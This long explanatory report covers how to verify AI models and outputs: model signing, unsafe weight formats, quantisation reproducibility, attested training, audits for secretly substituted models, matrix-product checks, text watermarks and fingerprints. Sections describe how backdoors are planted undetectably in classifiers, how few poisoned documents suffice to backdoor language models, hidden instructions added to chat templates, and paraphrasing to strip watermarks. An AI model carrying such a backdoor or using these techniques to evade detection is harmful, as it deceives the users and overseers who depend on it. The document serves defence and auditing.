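Suppose the hospital decides to download an open model and run it on its own computers. A model usually consists of many files: the weights in several pieces, the settings, and the tokenizer, which cuts text into word-pieces. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard format for signing all of them together. The developer's software hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. For files f₁ to fₙ and a private key d, the signature is

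σ = Sign(d; H(f₁), …, H(fₙ)).

The hospital checks σ like any other signature and compares its own hashes of the files with the manifest.

As with a website, the hospital also has to know whose key it is checking. OMS supports plain keys, an organisation's certificates, and Sigstore, a system for signing software. *Sentry* (2025) explains that Sigstore ties a signature to an online identity the signer has logged in with, and records both in a public log. The hospital names the identity it will accept when it runs the check. The developer can watch the log for signatures that others have made in its name.

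In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025), the project's leaders recommend checking a model's signature whenever someone uploads it to a sharing site, deploys it or builds another model from it. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but operators still have to set up the check by hand on the servers that download them.

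Users should check a model file before loading it, because some formats can run code. Python's pickle format, long a common way to store weights, holds instructions for rebuilding data that can call almost any function on the computer. A malicious pickle file could copy patient records as soon as someone loaded it. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025), a position paper, lists malware in place of a model among the risks of open models, and notes that attackers have already exploited some of these risks. Newer formats such as safetensors contain only numbers and a description of their layout, so loading one runs no code from the file. They don't help if the model also comes with scripts that the hospital has to run.

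Signing only the weights leaves another gap, because most chat models also need a template, the text that software wraps around each prompt, and an intruder could add a hidden instruction to it. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes attacks through templates and settings that a check of the weights would miss. Signing all the model's files together and checking the signature at inference stops these attacks, but developers rarely do this on open sharing sites. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, proposes extending signatures to records of how a model was made.

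### The signed file is often not the one that runs

If the hospital's computers have too little memory for the original weights, the hospital may download a quantised copy, which stores each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16. Usually somebody other than the developer makes this copy, so the developer's signature doesn't cover it. The person who made it can sign it, but that signature is no evidence that the copy came from the original weights.

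The hospital could check by quantising the original itself and comparing hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most-downloaded collections of quantised models in the GGUF format on the sharing site Hugging Face. Of the 198 that contained a weight file, none recorded everything needed to repeat the process exactly. In 148 cases, the original weights and other source data were available, but nobody had recorded the build environment (the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings), for which GGUF has no field.

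The environment matters because it can affect rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. If it rounds after the multiplication, it gets 1.02 − 1.02 = 0. Some compilers merge the two steps into one instruction that rounds only at the end, which gives 0.0001. Small differences like this can change how the quantiser scales a block of weights, and so change the file.

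The result of zero out of 198 is less serious than it sounds. Liu and Tsai supplied two missing settings and exactly reproduced seven of eight files from four collections on one common processor type, and five of eight on another. They also found a compiler setting that publishers of quantised models could adopt now. It produced the same file on every machine they tested, with almost no loss of quality.

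A perfect match would not show that the model is safe. Liu and Tsai point to an earlier attack in which a model behaves well until someone quantises its weights. An honest quantiser would reproduce the harmful file exactly.

### Backdoors in correctly signed models

Google (2023), an early promoter of model signing, acknowledged that a signature cannot be used to verify everything about a model. A correctly signed model can still contain a backdoor. The developer may have planted it, or an outsider may have poisoned the training data without the developer noticing.

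In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under certain assumptions, a dishonest developer can hide a backdoor in a classifier so that no feasible test detects it. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as pairs of drugs that interact and pairs that don't.

Their first construction works on any classifier h. The developer adds a small signature checker that looks for a valid signature in insignificant parts of the input, such as the last decimals of a patient's blood values. If V is the checker and p its public key, the altered classifier returns

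h̃(x) = the attacker's choice if V(p, x) accepts, and h(x) otherwise.

Someone with the private key can make a drug warning disappear by changing a few decimals in the input. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored model h̃ and the original model h differ. The proof assumes a secure signature scheme and covers only testers who send inputs and look at outputs. Someone who reads the weights might spot the part of h̃ that checks signatures.

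The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who reads every weight. The developer runs the agreed training method on the agreed data, and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. For every efficient test D, the difference

|Pr[D(h̃) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1]|

is then negligible, so D can hardly do better than guessing whether it has the clean classifier or the altered one. This proof covers two simple methods. One is random Fourier features, where the assumption is that certain lattice problems are hard to solve, and the other is a network with a single hidden layer, where the assumption concerns a different problem, finding a hidden sparse pattern in noisy data.

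Today's language models are far more complicated than either, and the second proof doesn't extend to them. So the theorem does not show that anyone has hidden such a backdoor in a chatbot. But if its assumptions hold, no general test can find every backdoor in every model, and a developer's clean test results cannot rule out a backdoor.

Goldwasser and colleagues also considered ways to disable a backdoor without finding it. A little extra training may fail, because the researchers could make their signature-based backdoor survive it. Adding random noise to the input can destroy the attacker's changes, but the defender has to know roughly how large those changes are. Checking the training run would work only if the check also covered the choice of random numbers.

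An outsider can try to plant a backdoor by publishing documents that the developer will collect as training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens. The number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant, so the share of the data that the attacker had to control was about 43 times smaller for the largest data set than for the smallest. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage, which would make large models harder to poison. It is uncertain whether the pattern continues in frontier models, which are much larger. A developer unaware of the backdoor would still sign the poisoned model.

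Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) proved that an attacker who works only through labelled training examples cannot give a backdoor the protection of a digital signature. A dishonest developer can avoid this limit. If training on m examples teaches a model to recognise the trigger, anyone else with m such examples can run the same training and obtain a detector. If the trigger is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's own training fails too. In experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, attack and defence both succeeded when the secret rule was simple, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

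This doesn't contradict the earlier theorem, in which the attacker controls the random numbers or writes the backdoor into the model directly. It is also of limited use to the hospital, because the defender needs access to the weights and inputs already labeled by whether they trigger the backdoor, and a hospital that suspects nothing has no such inputs.

### Attested records of training and testing

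A developer may claim that it trained a model without patient data, or that the model scored 80% on a medical exam. A signature on the weights is not evidence for either claim. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to record such facts during training or testing. The developer does this work inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), and the hardware signs a report of what went in and what came out.

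| Operation | What the signed report ties together |
|---|---|
| Preparing data | The original data set and the processed one |
| Training | The training data, model design, settings, tokenizer and resulting weights |
| Fine-tuning or quantising | The old weights, the method, any new data and the new weights |
| Testing | The weights, tokenizer, test questions and score |
| Answering | The weights, tokenizer, prompt and answer |

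The reports contain hashes of the data and weights, so the developer can keep both secret. Matching hashes can also link reports into a chain. If a training report and a test report contain the same hash of the weights, the test score belongs to the model that training run produced.

Large data sets are hard to check because they stay on an ordinary disk, where the host could alter a record between readings. The training program also reads the records in random order, which would change an ordinary hash of everything it reads. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore multiply the records' hashes together and keep the remainder after dividing by a large prime. For example, if the hashes are 3, 5 and 7 and the prime is 11, the product is 105 and the remainder is 6, in whatever order the program reads the records. If someone replaces the second record with one whose hash is 4, the remainder becomes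 7. Each hash also covers the record's position in the data set, so swapping two records changes the result.

This adds about 2.5 milliseconds per record, which matters little when the model takes much longer to process each one. With the data on disk, training GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, took 425 minutes instead of 401. When the data fitted in protected memory, the extra time was negligible. Calculating simple statistics about a data set took 577 minutes instead of 332, because the work on each record is quick, but the developer has to do this only once per data set.

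The hospital still needs someone to tell it what a hash represents. A report may show that the developer trained the model on the data set with a particular hash, but an auditor has to examine that data set to determine whether it contains patient records. A poisoned data set produces an equally valid report. Similarly, an attested exam score shows that the developer did not invent the number, but it is weak evidence of how the model handles a referral letter with hidden instructions.

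An attested training run could help against the backdoor that relies on tampered random numbers, if the approved program generated those numbers itself. But the system relies on Intel and NVIDIA chips, and Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks, so a developer who had extracted a chip's signing key could forge the whole history. They also leave training across many machines to future work, which rules out frontier models for now. Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust the chip, but one system they cite needs about 15 minutes for a single training step of an older image model.

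### Do providers serve the model they advertise?

A customer of an online service cannot inspect the model file. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes model substitution, in which a provider secretly uses a different model from the one it advertises and bills for. The substitute may be a smaller model or a more heavily quantised copy.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, tested 31 endpoints, each a version of Meta's open Llama models offered by one company, in the summer of 2024. They sent the same prompts to the endpoint and to the original weights. Let k be the average number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same word-piece. They calculated

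k(endpoint, endpoint) + k(original, original) − 2k(endpoint, original).

A user can compare a set of answers from the endpoint with a set from the original model. The test adds the average number of places where answers match within each set, then subtracts twice the average number of matches between the sets. The result should be close to zero if both sets come from the same model. If answers from the same source match in 12 places on average but answers from different sources match in only 9, the result is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. In one study, 11 of 31 endpoints differed from the original model by more than chance would explain, and each audit cost less than a dollar. The companies running those endpoints were not necessarily all cheating, because quantising the model, adding a watermark or a software bug can also change the answers, though a customer would want to know about those too.

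The evidence is stronger for unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", which sell access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where the answers come from. It found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 research papers and tested three in detail. Eleven of 24 endpoints failed a fingerprint test, which identifies a model by its answers to selected questions. In a trial with known models, the test wrongly flagged 3% of correctly labelled cases. At that rate, 24 correctly labelled endpoints would produce about one false alarm. A few of the mismatches are odd. For example, one endpoint sold as GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5, a more capable model, which is hard to explain as cost-cutting.

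For a hospital, the most worrying result is that all three services' versions of Gemini-2.5-flash matched the right model but scored only about 37% on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, compared with 84% through Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause. A hospital should therefore test a service on the kind of work the hospital does, as well as checking the model's name.

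A provider could also substitute only some of the answers, which is harder to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a method for this case. The auditor runs the claimed model on each answer and looks at how surprising every word-piece is. A word-piece to which the model gave probability q has a surprisal of s = −log q. If H is the surprisal the model would expect at that point and v its variance, the score of the whole answer is

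z = Σ(s − H) / √Σv.

Answers from an honest provider should score around 0, and only about one in 740 would exceed 3 if the scores followed a normal distribution. But honest providers use different settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, and differences in these settings shift every score. The auditor therefore finds the temperature that brings the average score closest to 0, then counts the answers that score above 3. The limit on that count comes from running the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

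In tests on 26 honest endpoints of two open models, the method wrongly flagged an endpoint at most 6.9% of the time with 200 requests. When 10% of the answers came from another model, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. Even with 400 requests, it failed completely against one older release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform under ordinary settings. The test by Gao and colleagues never detected a 10% substitution after the auditors adjusted it to tolerate the same range of honest configurations.

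The auditor also needs the weights of the claimed model, so the hospital couldn't use this method on a model whose weights are secret. *AgentProv* (2026) suggests checking which tools a model calls instead of what it writes, and warns that tests based on text can wrongly flag an honest provider. Its comparison against a trusted reference distinguished all 630 pairs of models tested. However, a provider that recognises the test questions can evade any outside audit by sending them to the real model and everything else to the cheap one.

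### Evidence for a single answer

Even with a good audit of 200 answers, a doctor can't tell which model wrote the summary in front of her. She needs the provider's cooperation to find out.

The provider can produce a zero-knowledge proof that the answer follows from the prompt and the weights it claims to use. It would first publish a commitment, a short value that ties it to those weights without revealing them, and the customer can then check each proof against that value. Allen and colleagues note that checking a proof typically takes much less work than repeating the computation. They add that people often say "zero-knowledge" when they mean only that a proof is short. This matters to the developer because a short proof doesn't necessarily hide the weights.

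Producing the proof is the slow step. A full proof for the 70-billion-weight model in *Seal, Then Sample* would take more than 11 hours if every part of the model took as long to prove as the five mentioned earlier.

A TEE can provide a receipt much faster, using the signed report on answering described above. In a test by Chantasantitam and colleagues, a single prompt to a model with 8 billion weights took 43 seconds instead of 14.5, about three times as long. They report this as an overhead of 66% because they calculate the added time as a share of the total. Most of the delay came from hashing the model, and a server could avoid repeating that step by hashing the weights once, when it loads them into protected memory. Over a session of 50 prompts, the added time was 4 to 13%, depending on the model.

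These receipts require a GPU with confidential-computing features. With an ordinary GPU, a TEE on the CPU can check the GPU's computations while it runs, using a method the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds invented in the 1970s.

### Checking a matrix product at random

Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices. Suppose the CPU asks the GPU for the product of two matrices A and B, each with 8,192 rows and columns, and the GPU returns C. Repeating the calculation in the usual way would take

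8,192³ ≈ 550 billion multiplications.

Instead, the CPU picks a random vector r of 8,192 numbers after it has received C, and checks whether

A(Br) = Cr.

The check calculates Br, multiplies the result by A, and separately calculates Cr. Each of these three steps multiplies a matrix by a vector, which takes 8,192² ≈ 67 million multiplications. The total is about 200 million, or 1/2,700 of the number needed to multiply A by B directly.

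For example, suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the GPU returns a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. With r = (2, 3), the CPU gets Br = (28, 38) and A(Br) = (104, 236). It rejects C because Cr is (104, 239), which differs from A(Br).

The check would have missed the error if the second number in r had been 0. In general, if C is wrong, at least one row of C − AB contains a non-zero entry. Once the other numbers in r are fixed, at most one value for the number multiplying that entry makes the row's products add up to zero. So if the CPU picks each number from N equally likely values, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/N. With 32-bit random numbers, that is less than one in four billion. The CPU must keep r secret until the GPU returns C, because a cheat who knew r could construct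 an error that passes.

The check saves less when the model writes one word-piece at a time, because A then has only one row and the product takes just 67 million multiplications. But B contains the weights, which don't change between requests, so the CPU can calculate Br once, keep it secret, and check each new product with about 16,000 multiplications.

*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applied such checks to models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Older systems used the GPU only for matrix products and left functions such as softmax to the CPU, so large intermediate results had to move back and forth between them. The paper's system, VeriAttn, also uses the GPU for the attention layers' softmax and has the CPU check the exponentials. For prompts of 6,000 word-pieces, the first word of the answer arrived about three times as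 fast as with the older approach, and three to five times as fast as with the protected CPU doing all the computation. zkLLM, a system based on zero-knowledge proofs, took around a hundred times as long as VeriAttn.

VeriAttn protects only the correctness of the answer. It does not hide the data from the GPU, so the host could still read the patient's record.

### Why honest results differ

The equation A(Br) = Cr holds exactly for whole numbers, but GPUs calculate with rounded decimals, so the order of additions affects the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum is rounded back down to 100. Adding 0.4 and 0.4 first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of small processors, and the order can depend on the chip, the software and how many requests the GPU is handling at once.

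For the same reason, the hospital can't just rerun the prompt on another GPU and compare the text. When two word-pieces are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may change too.

A checker must therefore accept small differences, so some tampering can go undetected, as in the check for stolen weights. A stricter limit catches more tampering but leads to more false accusations against honest providers. Liu and Tsai measured the same problem in quantised files. When a checker had to allow for different build environments, tampering spread evenly over up to about 0.2% of the weights could pass as ordinary rounding, and their statistical test missed a carefully targeted change. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the need for a tolerance by using whole numbers, but the provider then has to run a version of the model adapted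 to that arithmetic.

The table compares the methods. The figures come from different models and machines, so only the large differences mean much.

| Method | Extra work for the provider | Work for the checker | Largest model tested | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | Over 11 hours per answer, extrapolated from *Seal, Then Sample* | Typically far less than running the model | 70 billion weights, only partly proved | Negligible chance of a false proof if the mathematical assumptions hold |
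| CPU checks on a GPU (VeriAttn) | About a hundredth of zkLLM's time | The provider's protected CPU checks during inference | 14 billion weights | Small chance of missing an error; changes within the rounding tolerance pass; a broken CPU TEE |
| TEE receipt | 4–13% over 50 prompts, up to three times as long for one | Checking signatures and hashes | 8 billion weights | No random error, but a leaked chip key allows forgery |
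| Audit of the text (*API-TAIL*) | None | 2 to 8 GPU-minutes for 200 answers | 31 billion weights | False alarms up to 6.9%, some substitutes missed, no verdict on a single answer |

The hospital could reduce the computing time spent on proofs by requesting them for only a few answers, chosen at random after the answers have arrived. If the provider uses a different model for a tenth of its answers, a random sample of 44 has a 99% chance of including at least one that it cannot prove, since 1 − 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.99. At 11 hours each, those 44 proofs would keep a machine like the one in *Seal, Then Sample* busy for about three weeks.

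## Can machine-written text and copied models be traced to their source?

Machine-written text and copied models can sometimes be traced if the developer prepared for it. A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's text that somebody with the right key can detect if the passage is long enough and nobody has rewritten most of it. A fingerprint is a planted response, or a trait of the weights, that lets a developer recognise a copy of its model. Both can disappear, so failing to find one is weak evidence that a text or model came from somewhere else.

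### Counting green words

A language model picks each word-piece by a random draw, and most text watermarks influence that draw. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the simplest methods. Before each draw, software combines a secret key with the previous word-piece and uses the result to seed a random number generator. The generator selects a fixed share of the vocabulary, say a quarter, as the "green list" for that position. The software adds a bonus, δ, to the score of every green word-piece, and the model then draws as usual.

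A bonus of 2 multiplies the odds of a green word-piece by e² ≈ 7.4. If the model is equally likely to write "overcast" or "grey", and only "overcast" is green, the bonus raises the probability of "overcast" from 50% to 88%. If the model is 99.9% sure of a red word, such as the correct name of a drug, the bonus lowers that probability to no less than 99.3%, so the right name still almost always appears.

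The detector needs the key and the text but not the model. It recreates the green list at each position and counts the hits. If g of T word-pieces are green and the green share of the vocabulary is γ, the score is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, a text of 200 word-pieces would contain about 50 green ones by chance, with a standard deviation of 6.1. A text with 90 green word-pieces has a z-score of 40/6.1, or about 6.5. Text written without the key would score that high about once in 30 billion tries.

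Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a z-score threshold of 4, which about 3 in 100,000 unwatermarked texts would exceed, so a university that checked 100,000 honest essays would expect about three false accusations. The real number could be higher, because a phrase that a human writer repeats can score as green every time. The detector should therefore count each repeated phrase only once. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also notes that the z-test flags more unwatermarked text than its formula predicts. An exact test is possible if a separate weighted coin toss decides the colour of each word-piece, instead of a green list with exactly a quarter of the vocabulary.

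### Short, predictable and rewritten text

The table applies the same formula to weaker cases. It assumes that 45% of the original word-pieces are green, as in the example, and that a quarter of the replacement words are green. An original word-piece keeps its advantage only if the word-piece before it also survives, because the earlier one determines the green list.

| Text | Word-pieces | Expected green hits | z |
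|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 200 | 90 | 6.5 |
| A short passage | 50 | 22.5 | 3.3 |
| Only a third of the word choices are open | 200 | 63 | 2.2 |
| A tenth of the word-pieces replaced at random | 200 | 82 | 5.3 |
| Half replaced at random | 200 | 60 | 1.6 |
| Half replaced at random in a long report | 2,000 | 600 | 5.2 |

Light editing does little damage to a watermark, but a thorough paraphrase can hide the watermark in a page of text. In a long document, the watermark can remain detectable after much more rewriting.

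Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested about 500 passages, each 200 word-pieces long, from a model with 1.3 billion weights, using a green share of a half. The detector caught 98.4% of them at the threshold of 4, and caught all the remaining passages when the most predictable quarter was excluded. The passages it missed were typically text the model had memorised and reproduced, which leaves few word choices for a watermark to influence. The hospital's summary would have the same problem wherever it lists drugs and doses.

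### SynthID-Text and Claude's watermark

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text replaces the green list with a tournament. As *MirrorMark* (2026) describes it, the software draws several candidates for the next word, for example eight, from the model's probabilities and pairs them at random. The key and the preceding words give each candidate a number between 0 and 1, and the higher number in each pair wins. The software pairs the four winners again with new numbers, then does the same with the last two, and the model writes the final winner. A detector with the key recalculates the numbers, which average about 0.5 in ordinary text and more in watermarked text.

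This keeps the model's word frequencies unchanged on average. Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 60% and "grey" 40%, and the software draws two candidates. Both are "overcast" 36% of the time, and the two differ 48% of the time. If the key favours "overcast" at this position, the probability of "overcast" rises to 36 + 48 = 84%. If the key favours "grey", it falls to 36%. The two cases are equally likely, so the average is still 60%. A green list covering half the vocabulary, with a bonus of 2, would lower the average to about 57%. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates the general theorem for any number of rounds.

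Claude's text watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). The company reports no effect on quality in its internal tests. It also cites an experiment in which Google DeepMind watermarked some of its Gemini models' responses and found no significant difference in users' ratings. The watermark doesn't identify the user or show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. A translation by Claude carries the mark even if a person wrote the original.

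By December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* also listed older models as marked. The watermark may be unreliable in six of them if the customer changes the settings that control how random the answers are.

SynthID-Text's original detector is a trained model, so its error rate depends on how closely the text resembles its training examples. *TextSeal* (2026) uses a z-score instead, because a false positive may amount to a wrongful accusation. This choice seems right for a university or a court, which must be able to state the error rate.

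Outsiders have trouble confirming that a watermark is present. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) audited Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic states is watermarked, without access to the key. In the published test, a model writes some digits and then chooses one of four words, usually fruits. If a watermark is active, the choice should depend on the digits. Ten versions of the test found no sign of a watermark.

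One possible reason is that SynthID-Text leaves the watermark out when a run of words repeats. In an experiment on an open model, Desyatirikov made the software treat words in the prompt as already seen. The watermark still worked elsewhere, but the test could no longer detect it.

A redesigned test found that Fable's preference for one word varied by 57 percentage points with the last digit, compared with 7 and 12 points in two related models that had no watermark at the time. But the audit's planned verdict was inconclusive, because Fable refused 44% of the requests and refused more often for some digits than others. An open model without a watermark also showed a 59-point shift. After Anthropic started watermarking the two related models, one of them showed a shift as large as Fable's with no refusals, which is better evidence. The watermark is probably real, but for now only someone with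 the key can confirm it.

### Watermarks that nobody can detect without the key

SynthID-Text preserves the average, but somebody who asks the same question many times may still notice the preference at one position. Cryptographers want stronger guarantees, and *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) defines three properties. A watermark is sound if any text written independently of the key has a negligible chance of triggering the detector. It is robust if it survives a small number of edits. It is undetectable if, without the key, no efficient test can distinguish watermarked text from unwatermarked text noticeably better than by guessing, even if the test can request many answers. Goldwasser and colleagues set the same standard for hidden backdoors. Undetectability also protects quality, because any loss that a reader could notice would be a way to detect the watermark.

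One way to trace machine-written text is to use pseudorandom codes, which Christ and Gunn introduced in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024). A codeword is a string of bits that looks random to anyone without the key, but the key holder can recognise it even after some bits have changed. The software that generates the text uses these bits in place of ordinary random numbers.

Suppose the model writes in bits and the next bit should be 1 with probability 30%. If the codeword has a 0 in that position, the software writes 0. If it has a 1, the software writes 1 with probability 60%. Since 0 and 1 look equally likely in the codeword, the model still writes a 1 30% of the time. But the text now agrees with the codeword 80% of the time instead of 50%, and the key holder can detect that. Anyone without the key would have to break the code to detect it. One construction relies on the hardness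 of a problem called learning parity with noise, which means solving equations in bits when some of the answers are wrong.

If checking a watermark requires a secret key, a hospital has to trust the key holder's result. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023) uses a digital signature instead. The model writes a passage normally, software hashes and signs it, and the choice of the next word-pieces encodes the signature. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but an outsider can't put the developer's mark on a false medical summary.

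However, changing one word in the signed passage invalidates the signature. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) notes that only a few undetectable schemes resist forgery, and that none of those are robust. It proposes to fix this with a signature that tolerates small changes.

### Can a watermark survive a determined attacker?

*Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) argues that no watermark can be "strong", meaning impossible to remove without making the text worse. The proof assumes that an attacker can judge whether a changed text is still as good an answer, that the attacker can make random changes that often keep it that good, and that enough of these changes can turn one good answer into almost any other. The final text then has almost no connection with the original, so a detector that still flagged it would have to flag a large share of all good answers,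 including those written by people.

Robust watermarks are consistent with the theorem because they are designed to survive only a limited number of edits, while the theorem's attacker can make any number. The third premise is also doubtful for exact text such as dosing instructions, where most changes would introduce errors. But such text has little room for a watermark.

Anthropic replies that completely rewritten text may no longer count as AI-generated. This is reasonable if a person rewrote the text, but not if another model did.

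*Watermarks in the Sand* describes its own attack as not very efficient, and says weak watermarks are still useful against attackers who make little effort and for keeping AI text out of training data. It also suggests, without proof, that more capable models will help attackers more than defenders, because checking a text is easier than writing it. Rewriting text with AI was already cheap in 2026, so watermarks are more useful for sorting ordinary text than for catching people who try to hide where a text came from.

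### Signed records that travel with a file

Images and documents can carry a signed record of where they came from. The main open standard for these records is C2PA, which camera manufacturers also use. When Claude produces a PNG or JPEG file, it attaches a note recording that Claude made or processed it. The signature covers both the note and the content.

Anyone can check the record without a secret key or a statistical threshold. As with a signed model file, a valid signature shows who made the claim but not whether it is true.

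The record is also easy to lose. A screenshot doesn't copy it, and converting or re-saving a file can remove it. If the hospital receives a scan without a record, it can't tell whether the image came from an old machine that never made one or from an AI model whose record somebody removed. A watermark in the image itself is harder to remove, so the two methods work best together.

### What the law requires in the EU and China

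Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, as the law firm William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains.

The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out how to comply with the law. Files that can carry both signed metadata and a watermark should have both. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens. Bontcheva and colleagues acknowledge that watermarks are less reliable in texts not much longer than this. According to the European Commission, about 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, including Anthropic,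 Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Companies that don't sign must show that their own methods meet the law.

The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) do not require marks on source code, very short outputs or standard editing such as grammar correction, but they do require them on summaries. The hospital's summary would therefore need a mark unless it fell under a narrow exception for strictly technical material that stays inside the organisations involved. Anthropic marks translations even though the guidelines treat them as exempt, so a mark does not show that the law required one.

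They also state that marking alone is not enough, because people who may encounter the content need a way to detect the mark. For plain text, however, the code lets companies restrict the detector to verified experts. In December 2026, Anthropic offered its text detector only to some businesses and to eligible organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers, so a patient wondering whether Claude wrote a letter could not use it to check.

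People and companies that use AI professionally have a separate duty to visibly label deepfakes. They must also label AI text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. Hamit (2026) reports in *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* that a spelling check does not count as review. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

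China's labelling measures took effect earlier, on 1 September 2025. Providers must put a visible label on generated content that could mislead people, and a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. Online platforms must check for the hidden label and warn their users. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them, so tracing content depends largely on metadata, which is easily lost. Jiang reports that the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 goes further by calling for deepfake detection when governments release information and when courts collect evidence.

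### How a developer recognises a copied model

A thief who runs stolen weights under a new name will probably switch off any watermark that separate software adds to the model's output. To prepare for this, the developer can fingerprint the model before release by training it to give an unusual answer to a secret prompt, much like a backdoor but without the harmful purpose. If another company's model gives the same answer, it may be a copy.

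For example, suppose the developer plants ten prompts and picks each answer at random from 1,000 possible words. An unrelated model would get at least five right with a probability of about

252 × (1/1,000)⁵ ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻¹³,

or one in 4 trillion, since there are 252 ways to choose five prompts out of ten. The developer needs only to be able to send prompts to the suspect model.

This calculation works only if the developer chose the prompts and answers first. Otherwise anyone could question a rival's model, collect its oddest answers and call them a fingerprint. The developer can show that it chose the list first by publishing a hash of it before releasing its model, then revealing the list when it makes a claim. *iSeal* (2025) ties the fingerprint to a secret key so that nobody can claim a model by guessing. A match still doesn't prove theft, because the other company may have a licence.

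The other method compares the models' weights, so the developer doesn't need to plant anything in advance. Two models trained separately from random starting points should have unrelated weights. Across a million pairs of weights, their correlation would typically be within about 0.001 of zero, while the correlation between a model and a lightly retrained copy should stay close to 1. A thief can rearrange the weights without changing what the model does, so the comparison should use quantities that rearranging leaves unchanged, such as the product QᵀK described earlier. The developer also needs the suspect model's weights, which a company selling access online will not hand over without a court order. The method won't work on a distilled model, which has weights of its own.

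### Which fingerprints survive

Five studies from 2025 and 2026 tested whether planted fingerprints survive changes to the model. *CTCC* (2025) spreads the trigger over several turns of a conversation. *KinGuard* (2026) and *DNF* (2026) each compare a new method with older ones, including IF, which uses rare word-pieces as triggers, and Chain&Hash, which *DNF* appears to call HashChain. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) presents SimPrint, and *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) presents PROSE. In the table, fine-tuning means extra training on new data, merging means combining the weights of two models, for example by averaging them, and pruning means deleting some of the weights.

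| Change to the copy | Fingerprints that did badly | Fingerprints that did well |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Chain&Hash, erased entirely in both *KinGuard* and *DNF*; IF, unreliable in *KinGuard* | IF, at 100% in *DNF*; PROSE, detected in all four settings |
| Merging | Chain&Hash and IF, both quickly lost in *KinGuard* | KinGuard, near 100%; SimPrint, 100% with four merging methods |
| Pruning | ProFlingo, an older method, in *CTCC* | – |
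| Distillation | Five older methods, including IF and CTCC, in *The Shape of Ownership* | PROSE |
| 5 to 10% of the characters in the secret prompt deleted | Methods that rely on an exact trigger, in *KinGuard* | KinGuard, at 100% |

The contradictory results for IF are a reason not to rely on any single study. *KinGuard* trained on up to 52,000 examples, twice each, while *DNF* used 5,000 from each of two collections. *KinGuard*'s heavier training may explain the difference, though the studies may also have used different versions of IF. Every new method in the table did well in tests run by its own inventors, who also chose the methods to compare it with.

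PROSE has the most interesting result because its fingerprint can survive distillation, which defeated every older method in the comparison. The fingerprint is spread over the way the model handles a whole subject, so a copy trained on the model's ordinary answers can inherit it. But the copy's training data must include some material from that subject. A rival who distilled only the model's legal answers would probably not copy a fingerprint planted in its mathematics.

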